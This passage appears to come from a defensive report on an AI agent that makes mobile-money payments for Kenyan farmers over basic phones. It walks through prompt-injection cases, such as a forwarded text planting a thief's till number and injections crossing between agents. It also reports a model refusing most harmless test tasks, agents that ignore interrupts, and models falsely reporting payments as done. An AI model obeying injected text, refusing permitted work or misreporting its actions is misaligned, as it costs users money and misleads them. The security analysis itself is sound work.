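Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of each design but do not measure them. The most detailed recent figures come from an October 2026 paper by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They divided each of 97 harmless tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking among several cooperating agents. In the table, "separate channels" refers to their extension of CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data between agents by different routes.

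| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL with separate channels | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
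| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and no attack succeeded with separate channels. Fable 5's completion rates look low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because they resembled a security test. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. An agent pasted outside text into its request to the next agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. A phone service could have the same flaw if one agent summarises dealers' messages and another makes payments, even when each agent is secure on its own.

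Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to its steps before it saw any results. If Tumaini's list shows that the 10 kg bag is out of stock, an ordinary agent can look for two 5 kg bags, but a fixed plan may just stop. In other tests, an agent could not find the exact data requested and returned something close, and the plan continued anyway. The equivalent for the farmer would be an order based on the price of the wrong bag.

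For the older models, these results do not support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of undefended agents. For GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. On that evidence, CaMeL would be hard to justify for a general assistant.

The case for CaMeL is stronger for an agent that only buys seed. The agent's developers can write and test a few plans by hand, including what to do when a bag is out of stock, which should remove much of CaMeL's disadvantage. A failed order usually means the farmer has to send another text, while a theft costs 1,500 shillings. The tests ran CaMeL without security policies, so they measured how well it protects the plan, but not how well it protects the payee or the amount.

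Other results from late 2026 are mixed. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compared its own system with several others and found CaMeL the strongest of them, but agents using CaMeL completed considerably fewer tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) added a CaMeL-style check to agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear drop in attack success. A model trained to resist injections did better. Progent, another control in the same tests, cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured.

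*INFUSE* used a simplified check rather than the full CaMeL system and limits its conclusion to that version. Still, the result suggests that adding a gate to some of an ordinary agent's actions may not achieve much if the same model still reads outside text and chooses actions.

### A text about a new till number

Suppose a thief texts the farmer that Tumaini Seeds has a new till number, 771204. The farmer forwards the message to Jembe for safekeeping and, a week later, texts "Pay Tumaini 1500 for seed".

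| Stage | One model reads and pays | Separate models and approved payees |
|---|---|---|
| The forwarded text arrives | The model saves 771204 as Tumaini's new till | The software stores the text with an outsider's mark |
| The farmer orders seed | The model finds two till numbers and picks the newer one | The planning model sees only the order and chooses the saved shop |
| The software prepares the payment | 1,500 to till 771204 | 1,500 to till 482913, from the approved list |
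| The provider sends its PIN prompt | It shows the thief's registered name | It shows TUMAINI SEEDS |
| The farmer enters the PIN | The thief receives the money | The shop receives the money |

The agent with one model acts on a false fact, as a helpful human assistant might. The separated agent avoids the mistake because handling this order didn't require the forwarded text.

Now suppose the farmer writes, "Tumaini has a new number, it's in the message I sent you. Pay 1500 there." This time the task requires the number in the message, so the planning model correctly includes a step to find it. The reading model returns 771204, which is a valid six-digit till number and exactly what the message contains. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* explains that with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. The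 thief can therefore redirect the payment by giving a false number, without injecting an instruction.

The rule on approved payees still helps, because till 771204 is not on the list and neither Jembe nor the provider will pay it without the farmer's approval. But the farmer believes the message and may approve the payment. The name on the provider's prompt may reveal the fraud, unless the thief has registered a similar name.

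To catch this fraud, the farmer needs evidence that did not come from the text. Jembe could show this prompt before the provider asks for approval of the new payee: "This till came from a text, not from the shop's record. Call the shop on its old number first. 1 Shop confirmed 2 Stop". At 118 characters, it fits on one USSD screen. The farmer should call a number saved before the text arrived, because anyone who answers a number given in the text will confirm the lie.

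A call to the old number can also fail if the shop has lost that number to a SIM swap or stopped using it. The provider's records are better evidence if they show that the same verified owner opened both tills. Otherwise the farmer can ask at the shop, or wait a day in case the shop warns its customers. An outright ban on new numbers would be simpler, but it would keep customers from buying seed from honest shops that change tills.

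### Fixed menus and free text

Nobody appears to have compared prompt injection through USSD menus with injection through free text. The closest guidance is the action selector in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper, which limits a request to starting one of a few fixed actions.

A fixed menu gives more protection, because the farmer sends a digit instead of a sentence. If "1" means "Pay Tumaini Seeds", an ordinary program can match it to till 482913 without a language model. The farmer cannot accidentally paste in a thief's message, and outside text cannot add a new action to the menu.

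This protection disappears if outsiders can affect what the menu shows. Dealers may supply the product names, and whoever registers a till chooses its name. The loan advertisement in a Safaricom payment prompt, described earlier, appeared in a field meant for an account number. If a language model picks which shops to list, a misleading web page might cause it to list a stranger's shop first. The farmer would then press "1", trusting the menu, and the record would show a clear choice.

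A field for typing a new till number prevents the model from misreading the fraudulent text, but the farmer may still copy 771204 from it by hand and send the payment to the thief.

Menus also exclude many people who struggle with USSD, and free text or speech may suit some of them better. A sensible compromise is to let the farmer make requests in ordinary words, then offer a payment menu that a conventional program builds from the approved list. New payees should go through the slower checks on every channel.

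### Why a final confirmation is not enough

The provider's PIN prompt works best against attacks that make the payment differ from what the farmer wanted. A farmer who expects to pay Tumaini Seeds 1,500 shillings has a good chance of noticing an unfamiliar name or an extra zero.

There is some evidence that asking the user for confirmation also hinders attacks on voice agents. In laboratory tests, Chen and colleagues used hostile recordings to try to make three models read a user's calendar and email it to someone. The attack succeeded 95% and 83% of the time on two of the models, but only 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked for confirmation before sending the email. Nothing required Voxtral-Mini to ask, and most attacks on it still succeeded, so a payment service should use conventional software to require confirmation every time.

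An injection could do harm without triggering a payment prompt, for example by making the agent reveal what the farmer buys, hide a dealer's warning or save a false number for later. When a prompt does appear, approval fatigue may lead the farmer to accept it without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an action by voice could be much harder than reviewing it on a computer screen.

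The changed till number is a deeper problem because the farmer and the agent both rely on the same false message. Suppose, hypothetically, that thieves cause 1,000 false payment requests and farmers catch 80% of them at the PIN prompt. With no other defence, 200 thefts succeed. If a rule limiting payments to approved payees first blocks 950 requests, only 50 reach the prompt, and if farmers still catch 80% of those, 10 thefts would succeed.

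But many of those 50 farmers will have asked to use the new number themselves. If only 20% of the 50 notice the fraud, 40 thefts succeed. That is still far fewer than 200, but it is four times the 10 that a builder would expect by assuming that farmers still catch 80%.

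## Showing what the agent did and undoing mistakes

Some wrong payments will get past every check described so far, and the farmer then has to find out quickly where the money went. Asking Jembe is easy, but its answer is weak evidence. A language model writes its reply from whatever text it has received, so it may write "Done, I paid Tumaini" even if the payment tool returned an error. If it made a mistake about the till, its report will repeat that mistake. Someone else might also have forged the reply.

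The provider's ledger determines who has the money, so a conventional program should use it to fill in every statement about a payment. The farmer should also be able to check the ledger without going through Jembe. The evidence on receipts, reversals and complaints comes from mobile money and banking. Nobody appears to have studied how people dispute payments that an AI agent made over a basic phone.

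### Fake receipts

Many Kenyan shops accept a customer's text message as proof of payment. Business Today explains that an absent owner sometimes keeps the till's SIM card, so staff ask to see the confirmation on the customer's phone. Fraudsters show them an edited message. Kenyans.co.ke describes an app that produces such messages with realistic codes, business names and balances. The fraudsters, mostly in teams of three, order expensive items and pretend to be in a hurry so the seller hands over the goods before checking.

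Another fraud targets the account holder. In 2015, The Christian Science Monitor's *As mobile banking soars in Africa, swindlers target anyone with a cellphone* listed texts about an unexpected deposit among the most common tricks. The thief typically asks for the "mistaken" money back, and the victim sends real money to repay a deposit that was never made.

An agent could make this fraud easier if the farmer forwards the text and asks Jembe to return the money. Jembe should look for the deposit in the ledger before it drafts anything. Even a real deposit should go back through the provider's reversal process, because a dishonest sender could accept a refund and then request a reversal as well.

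There seems to be no published count of fake receipts, and the closest figures cover all kinds of fraud. For *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,000 users of digital financial services at markets in two cities and two rural counties. In the previous 12 months, 70% had experienced attempted fraud and 14% had lost money. The median loss was $19, or about 2,500 shillings. The sample does not represent all Kenyan users, and three-quarters of respondents used smartphones.

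*Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey Report*, by Blackmon, Mazer and Warren, cites a 2019 national survey that found 8.4% of mobile money users had lost funds from their accounts. Phone or SMS fraud caused 70% of those cases, so it affected about 6% of users.

Teaching people to recognise forgeries may not help much. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?* reports on an online survey that asked 1,000 people which of 12 text messages were scams, and concludes that information campaigns may be less effective than the researchers had thought. So the farmer needs a check that works even when the forgery looks perfect.

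### Checking the ledger without internet

A farmer with a basic phone can learn what the ledger contains either by reading a receipt the provider texts or by dialing the provider's code and asking for recent payments.

| | Receipt by SMS | Record by dialling |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The provider | The farmer |
| Can an outsider forge it? | Yes | Not without access to the operator's or gateway's systems, if the farmer dials the right code |
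| When the farmer learns of a payment | Usually within seconds | Only on deciding to look |
| What stays on the phone | The text, until someone deletes it | Nothing |
| What it needs | A phone that is on, with signal and space for the text | Signal and the PIN |

A service needs both a receipt to alert the farmer and a record the farmer can open by dialling a code to confirm the details. M-Pesa customers can open its menu on any handset by dialling `*334#`. The farmer should compare the payee, amount and reference number in the record with those on the receipt. The balance alone is a poor check, since other payments also change it and it doesn't show who received the money.

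The farmer should learn the code from the SIM card's packaging or the provider's shop, never from a text. Tumaini Seeds should also check its own till record before handing over seed, whatever the farmer's phone or Jembe shows.

A payment can go through even if the farmer never gets the receipt. If the farmer's phone stays off, the operator eventually stops trying to deliver the text. A basic phone with a full inbox may not accept new texts until the farmer deletes some. According to a case study from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, customers often accused cash agents of fraud when M-Pesa's early receipts arrived late or not at all. Farmers could suspect an AI agent of fraud for the same reason. If a receipt does not get through, the provider should show it the next time the farmer opens the menu.

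The provider's voice line, proposed earlier for approving payments, can also read out the payee, amount and time of the last few payments, so a farmer who cannot read does not have to show the account to a helper. If someone else in the household controls the phone, the owner needs the private notices described earlier.

### Two records of the seed payment

The farmer's record has to fit in one text. For the 1,500-shilling payment, the provider could send:

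"PAID KSh 1,500 to TUMAINI SEEDS, till 482913. Fee 3. 8 Mar 2027 10:03. Ref QX71B4. Jembe request 4821. Wrong? Text NO QX71B4 to 20999, free."

This message is 140 characters long, which leaves 20 to spare. It gives the action, amount, payee, time and reference, and tells the farmer how to object. Indian banks will soon have to send something similar. Under rules the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued in June, they must text customers an instant alert for every electronic payment above 500 rupees. The alert must include details such as the amount, time and beneficiary, and a number to which the customer can text an objection. Banks may not charge for the alert.

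A thief can copy the message format and list a different number for objections. The real number should therefore never change, and the provider should print it on the SIM card's packaging. Replies from that number should never ask for a PIN.

The provider needs a longer record that can settle a dispute:

| Item | Entry for the seed payment |
|---|---|
| Original request | SMS from the farmer's number, 10:01: "Pay 1500 to Tumaini Seeds for maize seed" |
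| Permission | Above the KSh 250 limit, so the farmer had to confirm |
| What Jembe told the farmer | Every message about this order, word for word |
| Frozen request | Number 4821: till 482913, KSh 1,500, expires 10:12 |
| Exact confirmation | "Pay KSh 1,500 to TUMAINI SEEDS, till 482913? Fee KSh 3, total KSh 1,503. Request 4821 from Jembe, ends 10:12. 0 to cancel. To pay, enter PIN:" |
| Reply | Correct PIN at 10:03; the system does not store the PIN itself |
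| Result | Ledger entry QX71B4; receipt sent 10:03, delivered 10:04 |
| Software | Versions of the language model, its written instructions and the payment program |

Jembe's company first holds some of these items, including the original text and the software versions. It should send them to the provider with the payment request, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. If it kept the only copy, it could change the evidence after a complaint. Both companies should correct mistakes by adding a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

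Investigators can use the software versions to find other victims. If an update made Jembe confuse two shops, the provider can search for every payment made under that version instead of waiting for each farmer to complain. A later test may not reproduce the mistake, even with the same version.

The farmer does not confirm each payment made under a standing permission, so the record must show the terms the farmer accepted, the running totals at the time and the rule that allowed the payment. Payment Expert (2026) raises this difficulty about India's plans for agent payments, where a bank may struggle to show that a customer consented to a disputed payment if the customer had given an AI a wide mandate.

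Dilip Asbe, the chief executive of NPCI, called for such records in June 2026. According to Stan, he said India could adopt AI-powered finance with the right protections. He wanted systems that could trace the instructions and consent a user had given an agent if something went wrong. The article does not describe what the records should contain or how long companies should keep them. When NPCI postponed its protocol for agent payments in September, an unnamed person told Business Standard that existing guidelines were written for human users and that the industry needed enforceable guidelines for agents.

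### How long to keep the records

A full record reveals more about the farmer's life than a bank statement does. Texts sent while ordering seed might mention a sick child or a debt to a neighbour. A hacker or a curious employee could read all of it.

Deleting everything quickly would also hurt the farmer. The Indian rules give banks up to 45 days to answer a complaint about domestic fraud, and a customer can claim for the bank's negligence without meeting a reporting deadline. A service that erased its logs after a month could destroy evidence while a case was still open.

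The service should keep the payment record for as long as the farmer can still bring a claim, or longer if the law requires it. It can delete conversation unrelated to a payment within weeks, and a voice recording once it has saved the key press and any words the farmer used to set a condition. A complaint about an order should pause deletion of everything connected with that order. Staff should need a complaint number to open the full record, and the system should log each time they open it.

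The farmer should be able to ask for a copy of the record, but a PIN entered on the phone should not be enough to get it, because a controlling spouse may know the PIN. Staff at the provider's shop can check the farmer's identity and hand over the record in private.

### Stopping the agent

The farmer must be able to stop Jembe even when Jembe is the problem. Each stop command should therefore reach the provider, which rejects any new payment request from Jembe. A conventional program should recognise the command, because a language model might reply in a way that discourages the farmer from stopping, or misread the command as part of an order.

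| Channel | What the farmer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SMS | Texts STOP, or its equivalent in a local language, to the provider's free number | The text may arrive late |
| USSD | Dials `*123*9#` | Needs signal at that moment |
| Call | Dials a free line and presses the 1 button or says "stop" | The line may be busy |

USSD is the best choice when it works, since the farmer sees the answer at once. Stopping should not require a PIN. Someone else with the phone could then stop Jembe to annoy the farmer, but that would usually only cause a delay. Restarting should require the PIN and the checks for a recent SIM change.

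The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a broader control, a "kill switch" that would disable every digital payment from an account. Its suggested channels for reaching customer payment controls include phone banking and IVR, both of which work on a basic phone. But standing instructions and payment mandates may be exempt from the switch. An agent's standing permission could fall under that exemption, and the agent would then keep making payments after the farmer used the switch. A stop command for an agent therefore has to cancel the standing permission explicitly.

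What happens to an order already under way depends on how far it has got:

| When the stop arrives | What happens |
|---|---|
| Jembe is still drafting the payment | The provider refuses the request if Jembe sends it |
| The PIN prompt is on the screen | The provider cancels request 4821 and ignores any PIN that arrives later |
| The provider has accepted the PIN | The payment goes through, and the farmer can dispute it |
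| A later payment is waiting under a standing permission | The provider cancels it |
| The shop has accepted an order but has no money yet | The order stands until the farmer or the service tells the shop |

The provider should put stop commands and PINs in a single queue so that its records show which came first. Its reply to a stop command should tell the farmer about any payment the stop came too late to prevent: "Jembe stopped at 10:06. It can no longer pay anyone. Already paid 10:03: KSh 1,500 to TUMAINI SEEDS. Wrong? Text NO QX71B4 to 20999." This message is 132 characters long, so it fits on one USSD screen.

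A farmer whose phone is stolen has to act from a borrowed one. The provider's helpline should freeze the account on modest evidence, such as the farmer's name, phone number and a recent payee, and require much stronger evidence to lift the freeze. A prankster who knows those facts could freeze somebody else's account, so the helpline should try to reach the owner through the second contact and let a shop lift a false freeze quickly.

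The helpline should also read out a complaint number and the time of the report. The Indian rules require an immediate acknowledgement with both, but allow the bank to send it to the registered number, where the thief would receive it. The time matters because the bank must bear any unauthorised loss after the report.

NPCI already uses AI for part of this work. Asbe said in June that NPCI's FIMI model had served more than a million users who wanted to cancel mandates or resolve problems, as Stan reports. A model like this can help someone who does not know which payment to dispute, but the fixed codes should work without it.

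### Why an instant payment is hard to reverse

When the provider accepts the PIN, it moves 1,500 shillings from the farmer's account to the payee's within seconds. A thief can withdraw the money from a cash agent or send it to another account before the farmer has read the receipt. By then, reversing the payment means taking money from someone else's account, which may be empty.

Card payments to merchants usually come with a dispute procedure called a chargeback. According to the central bank's paper, transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. Reported digital payment frauds in India rose from about 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and their value rose from 5.5 billion to 229 billion rupees. The bank says that in most fraud today, customers are deceived into approving the payment themselves, and that theft through account takeover is now negligible.

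The paper proposes a one-hour delay for transfers of 10,000 rupees or more, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. Payments above that amount make up about 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the money. If those shares hold for 2025, the other 55% of cases cost about 2,200 rupees each on average. The delay would cover most of the money, but it would not cover most of the victims, including nearly anyone who pays in the amounts common on a basic phone. It would also exempt merchant and recurring payments, so a seed order would go through at once.

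A provider could apply the idea more narrowly by delaying an agent's first payment to any new till for an hour, during which the farmer could cancel it by dialling a code. Payments to saved shops would go through immediately. For a farmer who needs the seed that afternoon, waiting an hour is far less of a burden than losing 1,500 shillings.

### How M-Pesa reversals work

A customer who pays the wrong person can request a reversal by forwarding the whole confirmation message to 456. Safaricom replies that the request has started and promises an update within two hours. The customer has to forward the message within 24 hours of the payment, according to People Daily, and Safaricom cannot reverse the payment once the recipient has withdrawn the money. A customer who has deleted the confirmation message, or never received it, cannot use the SMS route.

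Reversing a payment to a shop works differently. Citizen Digital's *How to easily reverse money on M-Pesa* advises customers who have paid the wrong till to call 100, where staff check the caller's identity before they start the reversal. If a seed payment went to the wrong till, the farmer would follow this process. Jembe could remind the farmer of the number, but it should not call and pretend to be the farmer.

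According to Safaricom's instructions for reversals through its WhatsApp assistant, the company contacts the recipient for consent. People Daily's *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests* (2026) reports that if the recipient refuses, the sender may have to approach that person directly or go to the police.

Asking the recipient for consent before reversing a payment protects honest sellers. Business Daily's *Fraud slows down uptake of mobile money payments* reports an older survey of 75 Kenyan businesses, whose main fear was that dishonest customers would request reversals. If Tumaini Seeds could lose 1,500 shillings whenever a customer regretted a purchase, it might stop accepting mobile money. But the same rule lets a thief refuse to return stolen money. If the money is still in the recipient's account, it would be better to hold the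 disputed sum there while staff compare both sides' evidence.

In the survey by Blackmon and colleagues, 80% of people who used payment services had at some time sent money to a wrong number, and 68% could not recover it. If the 68% refers to those who made the mistake, more than half of all payment users had lost money this way. The survey asked only whether this had ever happened, so the figures do not measure how often it happens.

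Only 43% of people who had lost money to fraud or had trouble with fees or service quality in the previous year sought help. Of those who sought help after losing money, 41% got some or all of it back. More than a third of all those who sought help spent money on airtime, travel or similar costs, averaging $3.09, or about 400 shillings, which is more than a quarter of the seed payment. A complaint line for an agent should therefore be free, and the receipt should include everything the farmer needs to use it.

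### Who bears the loss

A payment can be reversed only if the money can be found. If it has gone, liability rules decide who bears the loss. India's new liability rules apply to electronic payments from 1 January 2027. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability* (2026) lists seven sets of directions, each for a different type of bank, including payments banks, the closest Indian equivalent of mobile money providers.

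The bank has to prove that the customer is liable. If the bank's negligence caused the fraud, it must refund the customer in full, even if the customer didn't report it. The customer also gets a full refund for a "third-party breach", where an intermediary such as a payment app or a telecom company is at fault, rather than the bank or the customer. In that case the customer must report the payment within five calendar days.

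Customers who were negligent, for example by sharing a PIN, generally bear the loss until they report it. However, even a negligent customer can receive compensation once in their lifetime for a loss of up to 50,000 rupees, if they are an honest victim and report the fraud within five days to both the bank and the national cybercrime service. The compensation is 85% of the net loss or 25,000 rupees, whichever is lower. The scheme covers only frauds in the first year of the new rules.

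Kenya's rules give users less to rely on. American Banker's *Kenya Establishes Capital Requirements For Mobile-Payment Providers* describes early rules that required payment companies to have a way to address complaints within 60 days. The Central Bank of Kenya (2014) later issued regulations that also covered filing and resolving complaints, but TechTrendsKE reports that they left refunds vague.

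| | M-Pesa reversal | Indian banks from January 2027 | Kenyan rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's deadline | 24 hours by SMS | Five days for a third-party breach; none if the bank was negligent | Depends on the complaint procedure |
| Company's deadline | Update within two hours | 45 days, or 60 for a cross-border payment | 60 days under the early rules |
| Burden of proof | None set; the recipient may refuse | On the bank | No clear rule for refunds |
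| Who bears the loss | The sender, if the recipient refuses or has withdrawn the money | The bank, unless it proves the customer negligent or a third-party breach was reported late | No guaranteed refund |

Kenya may soon have compensation rules for digital fraud. Radio Generation's *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules* reports that the central bank called the lack of a clear redress system a critical gap and planned compensation guidelines by the end of 2026. In April it also consulted on a consumer protection framework for all licensed financial providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Bank of Kenya closes consultation on financial consumer protection framework* (2026). Vellum's *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework* describes that draft as mainly a way to harmonise and enforce existing rights. An inspector should check whether either text is in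 force before relying on it.

### When the farmer approved a misdescribed payment

Suppose the farmer again makes transport a condition of the seed order, and Jembe replies that the price includes it, although the shop never offered that. The provider's prompt correctly shows 1,500 shillings to Tumaini Seeds, and the farmer enters the PIN. The shop then asks for another 300 shillings for delivery.

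M-Pesa's procedure is little help. The money went to the right till in the right amount, and the shop did nothing wrong, so the shop can refuse to return it.

The outcome in India is uncertain because the farmer entered the correct PIN and was under no pressure. The rules there protect customers against "fraudulent" transactions, defined to cover payments made by a thief with stolen credentials, payments the customer approved under coercion or duress, and payments the customer did not authorise.

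A March draft from the Reserve Bank of India (2026) also covered a customer "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer" posing as a legitimate recipient, but the final text omits that clause. According to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), the new definition still recognises social engineering and impersonation. A narrower reading fits the wording better, since deception alone is neither coercion nor duress. The deleted clause would not have helped the farmer anyway, because Tumaini Seeds is an honest shop.

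The farmer's best argument is that Jembe caused a third-party breach. The definition of an unauthorised payment includes payments caused by such a breach, and the list of intermediaries is open-ended, so it could include the company behind an AI agent. The bank would answer that the farmer authorised exactly what the screen displayed. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI agent.

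In India, the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank in 2026 to repay about 3.8 million rupees that a customer had lost in a SIM-swap fraud. As Economic Laws Practice explains, the court held that proof of a one-time code or authentication was not enough to deny a refund. But that customer had not approved the payments, so the case would help a farmer whose PIN was stolen much more than one who entered it after reading a false message from Jembe.

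Kenya's planned guidelines are for victims of digital fraud. If Jembe misread a price list, there may be no fraudster, and the farmer's claim would be against Jembe's company under its terms of service or general consumer law.

Forkast reports a proposal in India that would make merchants liable for misrepresentation and AI providers liable for transactions outside the user's authenticated instructions. Users could get redress without first working out whose algorithm had failed. NPCI had not confirmed the proposal, and as worded it could still leave the farmer without a remedy. The farmer authenticated the amount and the payee with a PIN but sent the condition about transport in an ordinary text, so Jembe's company could argue that the payment stayed within the authenticated instructions.

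The service can close that gap by storing the approval together with the menu described earlier, which shows the farmer's condition before the PIN prompt. The record of Jembe's messages is just as important, because the provider's prompt and the ledger would show nothing wrong with the payment, and only the message about transport shows that Jembe misled the farmer.

Until the law is clearer, Jembe's company could promise a refund whenever the stored record shows that its agent misdescribed a payment. The provider could accept complaints for the company, so that the farmer deals with only one company. The promise would be expensive if mistakes were common. At a fee of 3 shillings per payment, refunding one 1,500-shilling order would use up the fees from 500 payments.

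## Testing the service and supervising it in use

One refund can use up the fees from 500 payments, so it is cheaper to find Jembe's mistakes before farmers do. Nobody appears to have published a complete test of an AI agent that makes payments over a basic phone. The plan below draws on a security guide for mobile money, studies of AI agents on computers, and older experiments with bank confirmations.

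| Stage | What the testers do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment rules | Replace the language model with a script that sends forbidden requests | The payment software refuses every one |
| 2. Channels | Drop sessions, delay texts and repeat messages on each operator's network | No farmer pays twice or without agreeing |
| 3. Attacks | Send hostile texts, price lists and audio | No attack moves money |
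| 4. Users | Watch farmers make practice payments, a few of them wrong | Every group catches enough errors to meet a target set in advance |
| 5. Limited release | Let a few hundred farmers make small real payments | Staff have reviewed every payment and found few mistakes |

The early stages are cheap and put nobody's money at risk.

### Payment rules and channels

The payment rules are conventional code, so testers can check them one at a time. They should use a script that stands in for a language model under an attacker's complete control. The script should request 250 shillings and then 251, try a third payment of 250 within 24 hours, use an expired permission, name a till that is not on the list, and send two copies of request 4821 at the same instant. If the software refuses every forbidden request from the script, it will also refuse the same requests from a confused model.

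Total limits need their own tests. In simulated tasks for AI agents, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that splitting a payment into small pieces worked every time without a total limit and never with one. It also found that an agent could save a false note to memory by claiming that the user had asked for it. The test script should therefore include false claims about who made each request.

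For the second stage, testers need real SIM cards from every operator. They should drop a session after entering a PIN, deliver a "YES" four hours late, fill the phone's inbox, and display the longest prompt in each script. Voice tests should use an ordinary phone line.

The ITU guide to USSD and SIM toolkit security, published in 2020, covers the network side. Its main tests also suit a service with an agent:

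| Test | Method | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| SIM change | Make one payment with the original SIM card and one with its replacement | The provider asks for no extra check |
| Handset change | Use one SIM card in two phones | The provider does not notice the new phone |
| Interception | Record the traffic between the phone, the mast and the provider during payments | The PIN or payment details are readable |
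| False menu | Send a USSD message that imitates the provider and asks for a PIN | The network delivers it |
| SIM programs | Send hidden commands to the SIM card | The card obeys them without a security key |

The PIN was readable in the guide's sample recording of the link between a SIM card and a handset, so testers should use practice PINs. The guide also recommends a daily limit for each customer and regular checks on who can read network logs. FIGI's *Digital Financial Services security audit guideline* (2021), from the same programme, adds checklists for fraud detection and availability.

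The ITU guide has no tests for a language model that misreads a request, answers the same text differently on two days, or follows an instruction written in a price list. Jembe could therefore pass every ITU test and still pay the wrong shop. The guide also doesn't test whether users understand a prompt or whether the service works equally well in every language.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
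|---|---|
| Wrong actions carried out | Wrong payments, orders and account changes, divided by all actions carried out |
| Wrong actions users approve | Wrong requests that users approve, divided by all wrong requests shown to them |
| Correct actions refused | Correct requests that the software or the user refuses, divided by all correct requests |
| Injected instructions obeyed | Attacks that cause any action or leak the attacker wanted, divided by all attacks |
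| Users who can say what happened | Users who correctly state the payee, the amount and whether money moved, divided by all users asked |
| Time to stop or reverse | Minutes from a stop command until the provider refuses new payments, and from a complaint until the money returns |

The first and third measures should be read together, because an agent that refused every request would never make a wrong payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports a similar pair of measures for AI models acting as approvers. The models refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, but only about 2% once the researchers set aside a flaw in the test material. Testers should read a sample of the refusals before attributing them to a fault in the service.

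For the last measure, testers should report the slowest 5% of cases as well as the median, because the median can hide a case where a farmer waits a week. The types of failure listed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) include agents that keep working after the user tries to interrupt them and mistakes that nobody can undo. Testers should therefore send the stop command at every point in a payment.

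Testers should use the ledger to decide whether a payment was right. Many agent tests use another language model as the judge, which is risky in some of the relevant languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes from Kenya, Singapore, the UK and elsewhere. One machine judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the machine judges were usually more lenient than the humans. Any test of Jembe's spoken or written replies therefore needs human judges who are fluent in the language.

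### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose Jembe handles 9,000 text orders in Swahili and gets 45 wrong, and 1,000 voice orders in Luo and gets 100 wrong. The overall error rate is 145 out of 10,000, or 1.45%. A manager who sees only the overall rate would not know that 10% of the Luo voice orders go wrong.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven AI agents in ten languages besides English. All seven scored 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English, and larger models did not close the gap. Software translated most of the material, so translation errors may explain part of the difference. *LoWAgent* (2026) also found that agents using websites did worse in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic.

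Testing only in English can also miss safety failures. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small open model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts across five other languages, including 8 in 75 attempts in Swahili.

Seah and colleagues, however, found that English had an advantage with only one of their two models. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tested agents in five Southeast Asian languages, found that the ranking of models changed between settings and that the same model's results could vary between runs. Testers should therefore run each case several times in every language.

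It is equally hard to guess which users will struggle. Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* reports that, in a small US study, people with less education or greater accessibility needs were more likely than others to check their ballots. A builder should measure and publish separate results for farmers who read easily, those who read a little and those who cannot read. If a group is too small to measure, the report should say so instead of merging it with another.

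### What 300 clean tests prove

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 tests:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

The rule of three approximates the upper bound on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation with no deaths so far is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI and says a 1% bound requires 299 clean tests.

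| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures that the bound still allows in 100,000 payments a week |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true number of wrong payments may be far lower than 1,000 a week, but 300 tests without a failure are too few to show that. At 1,500 shillings each, 1,000 wrong payments would total 1.5 million shillings a week. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

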